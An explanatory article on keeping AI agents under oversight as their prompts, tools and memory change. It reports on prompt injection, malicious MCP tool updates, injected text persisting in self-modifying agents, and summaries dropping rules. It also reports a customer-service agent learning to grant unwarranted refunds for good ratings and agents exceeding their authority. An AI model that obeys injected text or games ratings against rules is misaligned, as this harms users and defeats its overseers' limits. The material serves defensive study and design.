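# Which properties of an AI agent can stay fixed for oversight when its prompts, tools and memory change

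## What changes in a deployed agent, and why is approving its configuration not enough?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Agents write code, answer customers and handle paperwork, and organisations usually want somebody to approve an agent before they deploy it. That person reviews a particular set of instructions, tools and stored notes. Within weeks that set has changed, because a developer has reworded the instructions, an outside company has updated a tool, and the agent has saved notes of its own. Oversight then depends on finding properties of the agent that stay the same through these changes.

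### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software combines the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

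The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, stores the memory and carries out the tool calls; the model only produces text. (Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails alone.) Codex resends the conversation with every request, so what the model does next depends on its weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and on the input the harness has just given it. An agent's configuration is everything apart from the weights that shapes its behaviour.

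A configuration has several parts. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. Memory holds notes that the harness saves and adds to later prompts. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a task needs it. Many skills are plain text files that someone without programming experience could edit. A sub-agent is another model loop that the agent gives part of the job.

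The agent can affect things beyond its own text only through tools. For each tool, the model receives a name, a plain-language description and a tool schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. Bolin's example is a weather tool whose schema requires a latitude and a longitude, both as numbers. Many tools come from servers outside the organisation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits.

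Instructions and data reach the model in the same prompt, so the model can follow text planted in the data as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The company trains its models to recognise such text and monitors traffic for attacks, but says that even together these safeguards are not a guarantee.

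### Who makes the changes, and who sees them

Take an accounts-payable assistant, invented here for illustration. It reads invoices from a shared mailbox, looks up each supplier in the company's register and prepares payments for a person to release. The finance controller approves it on the first of the month. By the thirtieth, this has happened:

| Change | Who makes it | What the controller would normally see |
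|---|---|---|
| The prompt gains a rule about early-payment discounts | The developer | The edit, if prompts go through code review |
| A skill for credit notes joins the configuration | The developer, who downloads it from a public collection | That somebody installed it; seldom the full text |
| The payment tool gains an optional field: a web address that receives a copy of each payment record | The company that runs the tool's MCP server | Usually nothing |
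| Memory gains notes on forty suppliers | The assistant | Nothing, unless somebody opens the memory store |
| A sub-agent takes over supplier look-ups | The assistant | At best an entry in a log |
| Several hundred invoices pass through the prompt | Suppliers, and anyone else who can email the mailbox | Nothing |

The developer's own edits are easy to oversee because software teams already have habits for reviewing them. Those habits work less well for skills than the text format suggests. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) points out that a text file of instructions is in effect executable, because the model reads it and the harness then allows tool calls based on it.

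Tool updates come from people the controller doesn't know. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's list of tools can change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to the agent's software when the list changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) observes that the protocol doesn't require that software to ask the user again after the user has approved the server once. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports from the source code of VS Code's agent mode that approvals there are tied to a tool's name, so they remain valid when its schema changes.

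Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP ecosystem, found that 40.6% of servers with more than one published version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. This figure excludes changes to tool definitions, because the public registry doesn't keep versions of them. The census attributes the problem more to poor record-keeping and permissive defaults than to exotic attacks, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists added optional parameters, like the one in the payment tool, among the ordinary ways servers evolve. But attackers can also get a harmless tool through review and then change it. Security researchers call this a "rug pull", and *MCP-38* (2026) lists swapped descriptions, redirected endpoints and back doors in the code among its variants.

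The same tool call can also have a different effect after the tool is updated. If a call omits the privacy setting, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server creates a public code repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) confirmed both effects by running the two versions. It adds that comparing tool descriptions cannot catch a code change that leaves the schema unchanged.

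An agent can also change itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of a successful prompt injection on a static agent and on one that can rewrite parts of its own configuration. In the static agent, the damage ends with the session because a reset restores the starting state. An agent that writes to memory may save the injected text as a note or build it into a new tool, so the text returns in later sessions without further effort from the attacker. For the accounts-payable assistant, one forged invoice saying that a supplier has moved banks could become a note that affects every later payment to that supplier. When Lin and colleagues tried 40 such attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-modification, all 40 persisted, and its built-in scanner blocked one. This result should not be generalized to all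 agents, because OpenClaw, the other framework they studied, exposed far fewer openings.

Outside data is the hardest to review because it can affect the agent without changing any stored file. An invoice, for example, can enter the prompt, affect what the model does for a few minutes and then be gone. Long sessions create a less obvious version of this problem, because every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted. Liu considers this a problem for auditors, who may be unable to determine months later what information the agent still had when it acted.

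### Why the approval lapses, and why freezing is no answer

Lin and colleagues write the state of an agent at step $t$ as $\theta_t = (M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t)$: the model's weights, its text resources such as prompts and memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that joins them. Each step yields a new state from the old one,

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the run of observations, actions and outcomes during the step and $r_t$ is the feedback on them. In this notation the finance controller examined $\theta_0$. A month later only $M$ is what it was. Whatever tests the assistant passed, it passed in a configuration that nobody is running any more, and the configuration matters to the result: Liu cites a benchmark on which the same model scored anywhere from 48.4% to 56.8% depending on the harness around it.

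The company can't freeze everything. The invoices will vary because handling them is the agent's job. A tool on someone else's server can also change its behavior while its schema stays the same, and the company can at most refuse to call it.

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from the parts that a company can freeze. Liu reports that adding skills written and curated by people raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench, a test of agents with and without skills, from 24.3% to 40.6%. Liu also reports a separate experiment in which ten rounds of automatic changes to an agent's harness raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Most of the gain came from tools, memory and the software between them, with less from the system prompt. But skills that the agents wrote for themselves on SkillsBench gave no benefit or slightly lowered performance, so a company that forbade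 only those would, on this evidence, lose little.

Freezing also preserves old faults. GitHub's change of default from public to private made a careless call safer. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, let a call alter data even in read-only mode, and that version 0.22.6 refuses the same call. A customer who had pinned the older version for safety would have kept the flaw.

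The alternative is to approve limits on the agent and the rules for changing them, and to let the rest of the configuration change within those limits. For the accounts-payable assistant, the controller might decide that it may prepare payments only to suppliers in the register and only up to a set amount; that invoice data may go only to the accounting system; that only the controller may loosen either limit; and that the harness must record every tool call and the rule that allowed it. The developer can then reword the prompt, and the assistant can add notes to its memory, without a new approval each time. Each limit is supposed to be an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true through every change the system permits. A sentence in the prompt cannot enforce such a limit, because the model may misread it or an attacker may override it. Angie Jones of the AAIF, the Linux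 Foundation body that now looks after MCP, describes the division of labour this requires, in which the model proposes an action and a separate policy service decides whether it goes ahead.

Lin and colleagues argue that a static agent's weights and tool set can serve as fixed points for a defence, but that every component of a self-evolving agent can change, including the code that does the checking. This is a fair description of an agent with write access to its own guardrails, though a deployer can withhold that access. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime in which an agent may change what it can ask for, but doing so does not change what it is authorised to affect or where its information may go. The runtime's own code enforces these limits and does not rely on the agent's skills or self-written tools to do so. The guarantee depends on many things being sound, including that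 code, the operating system beneath it and the judgement of the person who clicks "approve".

### Four questions that are easily confused

Zhang separates four things that many agent systems combine: which actions the model can see, which it may carry out, where information may flow, and what the system records. The month in accounts payable shows why each needs to be decided separately.

An agent's action surface is the set of actions it can currently see and request. The credit-note skill enlarged that set. If the harness permits the agent to use every tool it can see, each such addition also gives the agent more power, and someone can gain that power by sending an email that persuades the agent to load a new skill. A tool's description of itself doesn't establish what the tool does, either. The Model Context Protocol specification requires client software to distrust a server's annotations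 about how its tools behave unless the server itself is trusted.

An agent's authority is the set of effects the system will let it have on real resources. AAIF gives the example of a support agent that a customer asks to change the shipping address on account 123. A typo in the ticket directs the agent to account 132, and the update goes through because its access token covers every account. The proposed remedy is a permission to change only that field on account 123, which expires once the agent has used it. Similarly, the assistant's prompt may include the payment tool all month while the system refuses any payment to a supplier outside the register. Such limits apply only to actions that pass through the layer enforcing them. Codex's sandbox, for instance, confines its built-in shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

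Oversight must also cover where data may go, as the new optional field in the payment tool shows. Suppose the assistant prepares a payment to the right supplier for the right amount and fills in the field. It has stayed within its authority to pay, but it has also sent a copy of the supplier's bank details to a web address that nobody approved. A check on the payment alone would miss this, so Zhang tests every outgoing call twice, once on the operation and once on the destination of the data, and the call must pass both tests.

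The record shows only what the agent attempted and what resulted. In the wrong-account story, the customer database accurately logged a success. Under Zhang's rules, no record counts as a permission. If the assistant's sub-agent finds in the log that the controller released a payment to a supplier last week, it still needs authority for today's payment.

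## How much does behaviour shift when the prompt, memory or tools change?

Suppose the finance controller had relied on the accounts-payable assistant's prompt to stop it from paying suppliers outside the register or paying more than the set amount. Experiments suggest that models mostly follow such rules at first, but that a later change to the configuration can reduce compliance, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes by fifty. This can happen because a summary of the conversation leaves the rule out, other text in the prompt outweighs it, or the agent has learned that a shortcut earns good ratings.

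### The same model in a different harness

The most direct test keeps the model fixed and changes the harness, the software around it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gave four models 156 cases on banking conduct rules in each of five harnesses. One harness let the model see the bank's policy only by searching for it, and another added a reviewer. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models with the reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. A test of whether the harness's effect differs between models gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that it does is only suggestive.

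*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that most of the harness designs it tested barely changed safety scores. The exception was map-reduce, which cuts the input into pieces, handles each one separately and merges the results. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average of the two would show almost no change.

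Averages can hide changes within a single model as well. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which measured task success and not rule-keeping, ran Qwen on the same 570 cases in two harnesses and found no clear difference in the overall success rate. But the outcome differed on 134 cases, with Qwen succeeding on 75 only in the first harness and on 59 only in the second. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a case counted as a success if two of three runs succeeded. Even so, a steady pass rate after a change of harness is weak evidence that the agent still passes the same cases.

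Behaviour shifts most when someone is attacking the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT models on their own with the same models inside research-agent harnesses. Some harnesses raised compliance with harmful requests, while others left it unchanged or lowered it. Under one adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of requests on its own and 38–60% inside a harness. The refusal behaviour that weakened came from the model's training, so one might have expected it to be more stable.

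### Rules that a summary leaves out

Most harnesses, including Codex, shorten long conversations, usually by asking a model to summarise them. Developers call this compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) isolated its effect on whether models follow rules. Each test session stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then added harmless work, then asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked the resulting tool call, so deciding whether the model had broken the rule required no judgement.

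None of the seven models broke a rule when they had the full history. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Without any rule, the models did the forbidden thing in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

Chen also tested whether the missing rules caused the violations. In 81 compacted sessions, models never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of the rules it had dropped. When the rule was deleted from a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and restoring the rule lowered that to zero. GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries. It broke rules in 53% of sessions when given DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek broke them in 13% when given GLM-5.1's. The last two percentages are based on 15 sessions each.

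The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the rule was stored. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction and by 45 points when it was a memory entry. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness carries over intact. Chen's fix, copying the rule back into the prompt after every compaction, reduced violations to zero in the main experiment and added about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but it failed in some harder tests. The 30% figure can't be used to predict the violation rate of any particular product, because Chen deliberately made the summaries short. The rate was 7% with a 300-word summary and 28% with a 15-word one.

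*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looked at long runs by stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The first message gives three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing one of these rules, and the tenth was missing about two.

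Triggering compaction earlier or later hardly changed the performance of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent could reread its code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A team that watched only task scores would not have noticed that rules were missing. However, losing a rule doesn't mean the agent broke it, and the count of lost rules comes from only two programming tasks.

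*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example closer to office work. A summary leaves out the user's condition on an email clean-up and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. The paper's remedy is similar to Chen's, with a separate program that extracts the user's conditions and stores them outside the summary.

### Rules that other text outweighs

Other context can also override a rule that is still in the prompt. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life affect professional tool calls. In one of its 105 scenarios, the agent's memory includes a note that the user skims novels. When the user asks for a large merge of product catalogues, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick", where it would otherwise have chosen "comprehensive".

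Each scenario names the critical settings of a tool, $P^*$. The researchers ran it with no memories, with neutral memories and with five or six biased ones, and counted the settings $D_c$ that moved to a worse value than in the run without memories. The degradation rate is

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|},$$

and the drift is the difference between the biased and neutral rates, $\Delta = r_b - r_n$. Across eight models, $r_n$ lay between 0.05 and 0.12 and $r_b$ between 0.38 and 0.83. The effect also appeared with tool schemas copied from real MCP servers: in one test the model created a GitLab project as public that should have been private, and so exposed code covered by US health-privacy law.

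Dabas and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 in its system prompt to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. The degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33. With neutral memories it was 0.07, so the instruction removed only about 40% of the excess. This may be partly because of how models represent such memories. Inside Llama-3.3-70B, biased memories pushed the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or cheap. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

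These rates measure susceptibility, because a model rewrote the scenarios up to three times to make the drift as large as possible. Nobody knows how often ordinary memories would cause such drift. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared words with the task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Work-related memories can also make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software problems for three rounds and distil its experience into strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling it to treat its memories as reference material raised the rate to only 66.9%. These results come from a single model.

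### Shortcuts that worked

Shao and colleagues also studied a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, which handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored what happened in each. Its safety record was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The collapse involved no attacker and no rule lost in a summary.

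To test whether stronger models would do this, the team wrote 40 short case histories in which one kind of action had always scored well, each followed by a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose reassurances had scored well told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the previously successful action over the user's or the company's interest in more than 60% of cases. None of them did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows that models will follow a misleading track record, but not how often real work produces one.

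Changing an agent's workflow can also shift its behaviour. Shao and colleagues used a program that rearranges an agent's steps to raise its coding score. After 20 rounds, the program had settled on generating three answers and picking the best. The refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this workflow looks harmless. The selection step favoured more detailed answers, which were more dangerous when the request was harmful.

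Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, describe the general form of the problem. At each step the agent has a set of possible updates $\Delta_t$ to its own memory, tools or workflow, and draws one of them:

$$\delta_t^{\star} \sim \pi^{\text{evo}}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{evo}}$ is the agent's way of choosing updates, $\hat{u}_t$ is a measure of how useful each update seems, and $c_t$ is the set of checks each update must pass. A customer's rating is part of $\hat{u}_t$. The company's policy on refunding people who aren't owed money belongs in $c_t$, and if nobody has put it there, the refund habit passes the checks. According to the survey, evidence that an update is useful is not permission to use it more widely.

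### How a note gains the force of an instruction

The survey follows a single piece of information through the system as an agent observes it, saves it as evidence, later reads it as an instruction, builds it into a workflow and finally uses it to fill in a tool call. In accounts payable, for example, an assistant might read in an email that a supplier has changed banks. It saves this as a fact about the supplier, shortens it to "use the new account", copies that into a skill for urgent payments, and pays into the new account. Nobody decided that an email may set a bank account. The survey distinguishes permission to store an item from the item's right to influence a later action, which it calls activation authority. Most memory systems handle only permission to store.

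The original text doesn't have to be malicious, either. Dabas and colleagues found that when off-the-shelf memory software saved a preference from an innocent remark, it often removed the personal context. The model later received a general directive, with no indication that the remark had been about something like dinner.

The other 2026 survey, by Lin and colleagues, compares static agents with self-evolving ones. A static agent's weaknesses are present at deployment, its developer chooses the data it learns from, and one exploit has one effect. A self-evolving agent can acquire weaknesses after deployment, from data it generates itself, and the effects of an exploit can compound. For example, a false memory may distort the feedback that the agent uses to choose further training data, which makes the next false entry harder to catch. The survey counts an agent as self-evolving only if its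 changes are meant to improve performance, persist between sessions and happen without a person approving each one, so an assistant that merely saves every conversation doesn't qualify.

Lin and colleagues reviewed the literature, divided the ways to attack such agents into 25 categories, and judged that 17 have no effective defence. Their measurements come from the Hermes case study, whose 40 attacks covered confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, so the result does not depend on one kind of payload.

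An agent's honest mistake can persist across sessions in a tool it wrote, just as injected text can. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, where the first task invited the agent to write a tool and the second invited it to reuse the tool in a riskier setting. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from customer records, then later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that can identify a patient. The agents also did poorly at screening other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, even the most careful model refused to turn them into tools only 7.28% of the time. Explicitly asking for a safety check raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

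Rules lose force in a similar way when agents hand work to each other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, read-only permission becomes permission to edit a live system's configuration as one agent delegates work to another. They argue that a rule has force only if it is available when the agent acts, is tied to the authority the agent is acting under, can be checked against what the action would do, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later.

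Li and colleagues mainly argue a position, and their data bear on one part of it. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and found private information leaking into 27.2% of final answers, and into the messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. Filtering the final answers cut the first figure to 2.9% but did not change the second. Checking every internal transfer would have cut internal leaks to 4.6%, though the agents in these recorded runs could not react to being blocked. These results show that a reviewer who reads only final answers will miss most leaks. The paper does not measure how quickly a rule weakens as it passes along a chain of agents.

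### Will better-trained models keep to their rules?

There is some reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve. *ActBench* (2026), a safety test for office agents, found that swapping the model while keeping the harness changed the attack success rate by 84.3%, more than swapping harnesses did. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol inside the Codex harness. Both completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of its tasks, yet their attack success rates differed by 39.3 points. The paper attributes the gap to safety training, which is plausible, but the comparison alone can't establish that.

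Chen's results also support this. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 points, but it raised violations of norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. For GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compaction raised violations of both kinds very little.

The trouble is that newer models are not reliably steadier. The memory experiment by Dabas and colleagues covers models released over about fifteen months:

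| Model | Released | Degradation, neutral memories | Degradation, biased memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
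| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The oldest model did best, and both the GPT and Gemini lines got worse from one version to the next. GPT-5.2 did comparatively well even though the researchers had tuned the scenarios against it. Dabas and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for personalising their answers and rarely penalises them for doing so when it is inappropriate. If they are right, general improvements in models won't fix this, but training against it might. *V³AST-Bench* reports that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

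Some of the largest effects come only from older models. Shao and colleagues ran the refund and workflow experiments on Qwen2.5-72B, and the models that approved malicious code were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation. Models from late 2026 may not do as badly. The evidence on 2026 models is narrower. Summaries by models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drop rules, irrelevant memories change the tool settings that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose, and a harness can make GPT-5.5 much easier to attack.

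Training also can't supply rules specific to one deployment. A model can learn before deployment not to leak social security numbers, but somebody has to supply a company's payment limit through the configuration. The controller could put that limit in the system prompt, where Chen found that compaction did no harm. But GPT-5.4 followed the instruction to ignore irrelevant memories only part of the time, even though that instruction was also in the system prompt.

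## What makes a property fit to be held fixed?

The finance controller needs limits that will still hold after any edit to the accounts-payable assistant. Computer scientists have a standard way to prove that a property will survive unforeseen changes, but it works for only some properties of an agent.

### Proving that a limit survives every change

An invariant is inductive if it is true at the start and every permitted change preserves it. Write $s_0$ for the starting state and $s \to s'$ for a permitted change from one state to another. A property $I$ is inductive if

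$$I(s_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(I(s) \text{ and } s \to s'\big) \Rightarrow I(s').$$

If both conditions hold, $I$ is true after one change, therefore after two, and so on. This reasoning requires a list of every kind of change, but not a prediction of which changes will come or in what order. For an agent, the list must include edits to prompts, memory and tools as well as ordinary tool calls.

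Suppose the assistant's state is $s = (P, M, T, G)$, where $P$ is its prompt, $M$ its memory, $T$ its tools and $G$ its grants. Each grant names an operation and an account, such as "pay account 17". The controller also sets a ceiling $C$ on what the assistant may ever be permitted to do. Here $C$ is the set of payments to accounts in the supplier register. Let $E(s)$ be the set of payments that the harness would carry out in state $s$ if the model requested them. The controller wants $E(s) \subseteq C$ to stay true.

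At first, the assistant has one payment tool, whose own code accepts only suppliers in the register. Then the developer installs a general bank-transfer tool that accepts any account number. Whether the assistant can now pay an account outside the register depends on what the harness checks before it carries out a call.

If the harness checks only that the tool is in $T$, the installation breaks the limit. $E(s)$ now includes a transfer to any account in the world, although nobody edited a permission. If the harness instead requires a matching grant in $G$, the new tool makes no difference to what the assistant can pay. Installing it leaves $G$ as it was, so

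$$E(s') \subseteq G' = G \subseteq C.$$

The same line covers a reworded prompt or a new note in memory, since neither of them changes $G$.

This proof relies on $G \subseteq C$, which is stronger than the condition the controller asked for. Suppose someone had granted the assistant permission to pay an account outside the register, but none of its tools could make such a payment. Then $E(s) \subseteq C$ would be true only because a tool was missing, and installing the transfer tool would make it false. A reviewer should therefore treat an excessive grant as a fault even if the agent cannot currently use it.

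$G$ itself can also change. The limit still holds if the harness rejects every new grant outside $C$, but it fails if the assistant can write its own grants.

Proving by induction that a limit survives change is usually the easy part, and the proof is no evidence that the limit is the right one. In the 1970s, Bell and LaPadula built a model of military computer security in which a program may not read files classified above its clearance or write to files classified below its current level. Their "Basic Security Theorem" uses the kind of induction described above to show that a system stays secure if it starts secure, never adds a forbidden access, and withdraws any access that a change of levels has made forbidden. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) reverses the rule about writing, so that a program can copy secrets into an unclassified file,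 and proves the same theorem for the altered model.

### Four tests for a limit

The payment example suggests what to look for. A property is fit to be held fixed if:

1. it concerns effects outside the model;
2. nothing the agent can write decides whether it holds;
3. every action it covers passes through the check;
4. a violation shows at a definite moment.

Effects outside the model matter because the proof has to cover prompts that don't exist yet. Preserving the model's caution about unfamiliar suppliers would require a proof that no future prompt or memory could reduce it, and nobody knows how to prove that for a large language model. The proof about grants doesn't depend on what the model will do, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word the model produces.

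The requirement about writing covers more than the agent's memory. An agent also fills in the arguments of every tool call, and some agents write skills, tools and log entries. The assistant may choose the account number in a payment request, provided that the harness compares the number with a register the assistant can't edit. The harness should ignore a field in the same request where the assistant marks the supplier as verified. Haryanto's 2026 workshop paper, *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, gives the example of an agent that may recommend spending only while the company has at least six months of cash. The agent cites a figure in its justification, but the check uses current evidence, and the design keeps facts from official records separate from a model's summaries and forecasts. The requirement also covers indirect writing, such as when the assistant can change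 the register through a tool for updating supplier details.

The requirement that every action pass through the check is old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which compares each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson counts any program that may skip the check as part of the security apparatus and holds it to the same standard.

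Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have fixed this, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A harness repeats this mistake if it checks every call to the payment tool but also gives the agent a command line on a machine that stores the bank password.

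Schneider notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has found every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. For the assistant, the definition of "pay" has to cover the payment tool, a command sent straight to the bank's interface, an email instructing the bank, and a change to the bank details on a payment already waiting for release.

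### Why "never" is easier to enforce than "eventually"

Schneider also explains why a violation must show at a definite moment. He considers monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows the steps so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the breach. If $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps and $\hat{P}$ the rule, the requirement that breaches show in finite time is

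$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]).$$

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. "Never pays an account outside the register" is one, because the monitor can refuse the request that would break it. "Eventually pays every valid invoice" is not, because the assistant might still pay any outstanding invoice later, so a monitor can never establish a violation from the record so far. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block the seller's other actions, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

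Adding a deadline solves only part of this problem. "Pays every valid invoice within thirty days" fails at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect the failure and alert somebody. It can't prevent the failure, because it can only stop the agent, and a stopped agent won't pay the invoice. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more than monitors that can only halt a program. But a monitor that paid overdue invoices itself would have to do the assistant's job of determining which invoices are valid.

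Rules about information can't always be checked from a single run, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have contained if the secret had been different. Monitors enforce stricter rules instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after the program has read a file, which also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

### Fixing the rules for change

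So far the ceiling $C$ has stayed fixed while everything else changed. In practice permissions change too, and two early results in computer security show what can then go wrong.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table by adding or deleting rights and by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A command may first check that certain rights are present. A right leaks if some command enters it in a cell that didn't contain it before. The practical question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from today's table, can leak a given right.

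No algorithm can decide for every permission system whether a given right can leak. The proof builds a permission system that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and a further right marks the machine's position and current state. The system's commands reproduce the machine's moves, and one of them creates a new subject whenever the machine moves past the last cell represented so far. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

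Harrison and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding a method that works for a restricted class of systems. They show that the question has an algorithm if each command performs only one basic operation, or if no command can create anything, though in both cases the answer may take impractically long to compute. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, one of them in the proof about how hard the single-operation case is, for which they give a correction.)

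The take-grant model shows how much it can help to fix a small set of commands permanently. A program may take rights from another program if it holds a "take" right over that program, pass its own rights to a program over which it holds a "grant" right, create new objects, and give up rights. An algorithm can then decide, in time proportional to the size of the system, whether a right can spread, even if programs create new objects without limit. However, many sensible policies can't be expressed with those few commands.

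An agent that starts sub-agents and gives them permissions is creating subjects and entering rights, as in the undecidability proof. If every team in a company writes its own rules for passing on permissions, it may be impossible to determine whether an agent run by a supplier could get the right to pay. It can be possible if there are only a few simple rules and nobody may change them. Harrison and colleagues also suggest leaving trusted people out of the table when checking this. The controller can always grant a payment right, so the check is more useful if it shows which agents could get that right without the controller's help.

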